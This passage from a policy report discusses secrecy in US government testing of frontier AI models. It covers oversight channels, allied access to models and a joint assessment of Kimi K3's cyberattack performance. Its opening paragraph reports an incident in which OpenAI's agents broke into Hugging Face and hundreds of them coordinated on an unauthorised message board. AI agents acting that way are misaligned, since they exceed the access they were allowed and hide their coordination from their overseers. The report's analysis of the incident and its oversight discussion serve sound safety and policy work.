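Secrecy also cuts the government off from outside expertise. On 26 August, about six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published their own analysis the same day. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how some 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and found that around 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy points out that the researchers working on this failure cannot tell whether the government's tests check for it. They therefore can't warn officials if the tests miss it.

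### Who can check secret work

Democracies have ways of checking secret work without publishing it. The American ones mostly predate AI:

- *Cleared legislators.* The intelligence committees of Congress can hear classified evidence, question officials and withhold money. Members can't tell voters what they heard, and may have few staff who are allowed to help them understand it.
- *Inspectors general.* These officials work inside agencies, have wide access to records, and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Presidents can dismiss them, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.
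- *Courts.* In a freedom-of-information case, a judge can read disputed documents in private before deciding whether an agency may withhold them. The judge rules on disclosure and not on whether the policy is any good.
- *Delayed publication.* Many classified American records become public automatically after 25 years, unless an exemption applies.

Little is publicly known about how anyone has used these oversight channels for frontier AI. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for basic information about the framework, which suggests that they had not obtained it through ordinary oversight. No inspector general appears to have published a review of the framework or the June directive. Closed briefings may have taken place, but they leave little public trace.

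GOLD EAGLE depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. In September, those protections were due to expire at the end of the month, and a senior official had said that without them "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Congress could therefore have made an extension conditional on seeing how the clearinghouse works and who takes part, which is why Protect Democracy wanted the documents quickly.

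Delayed publication may suit model tests best, but the delay would have to be much shorter than 25 years because developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. CAISI could publish its test of an American model once the developer had fixed the flaws CAISI found, or after a set period such as 90 days. That would be too late to influence the release, but customers could still use the report, and other researchers could check whether the government had tested the right things.

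Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would meet part of this proposal, because committees would receive a copy of each order within three days.

### Allies and countries without frontier developers

Foreign governments also depend on what the United States lets them see. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the executive order as giving the United States an exclusive preview of new models before any other trusted partner, with a classified threshold for which models it covers. Consistent with that account, the administration had asked for American agencies to test new models before Britain's AISI, according to reports in September 2026.

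A government that gets access to a model later has less time to test it before release. Suppose a developer has a model ready on 1 October and plans to release it on 10 November. If both governments start at once, AISI has 40 days to test it. If the Americans have sole access for the first 30 days, AISI has ten. The developer would then hear about any danger AISI finds shortly before the release, when American officials may already have decided who gets access. AISI could learn of problems sooner if the Americans shared their results, but it would then rely on their judgement about what to pass on.

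There are some reasons for letting the Americans test models first. The developers are in the United States, American officials have legal powers over them, and fewer copies of an unreleased model mean fewer chances to steal it. These reasons would equally justify joint testing at one secure site, which would not delay Britain.

A government that can test only public models may have an outdated idea of the danger. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a report of 30 March 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, for about £65 per attempt, but that none could finish it. Eight days later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. British officials may well have known more in private, but anyone who relied on the published report would have been surprised.

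Most countries are in a weaker position than Britain. The United States and China control about 90% of frontier computing power, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Countries in this position can try to build their own expertise. Germany decided on 8 June to set up an AI security institute, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. An international network of government testing bodies, whose ten members include Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, publishes shared methods, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. These methods help a country run tests but don't give it access to a model.

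Open-weight models are easier for governments to test, because they can run them on their own computers without asking anyone. Many of the best are Chinese. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of one of these, Kimi K3, a week after its developer, Moonshot, released it. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a 32-step company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten. On a harder test of 41 recent flaws in Google's V8 browser engine, it never gained full control, while the most capable closed models did so about 20 times.

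The testers could make that comparison only because they had access to the American models with safeguards switched off. A country without such access could measure Kimi K3 but not tell how far ahead the American models were. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee could cover testing as well as use, for example by letting an ally examine a model on the same day as the American agencies.
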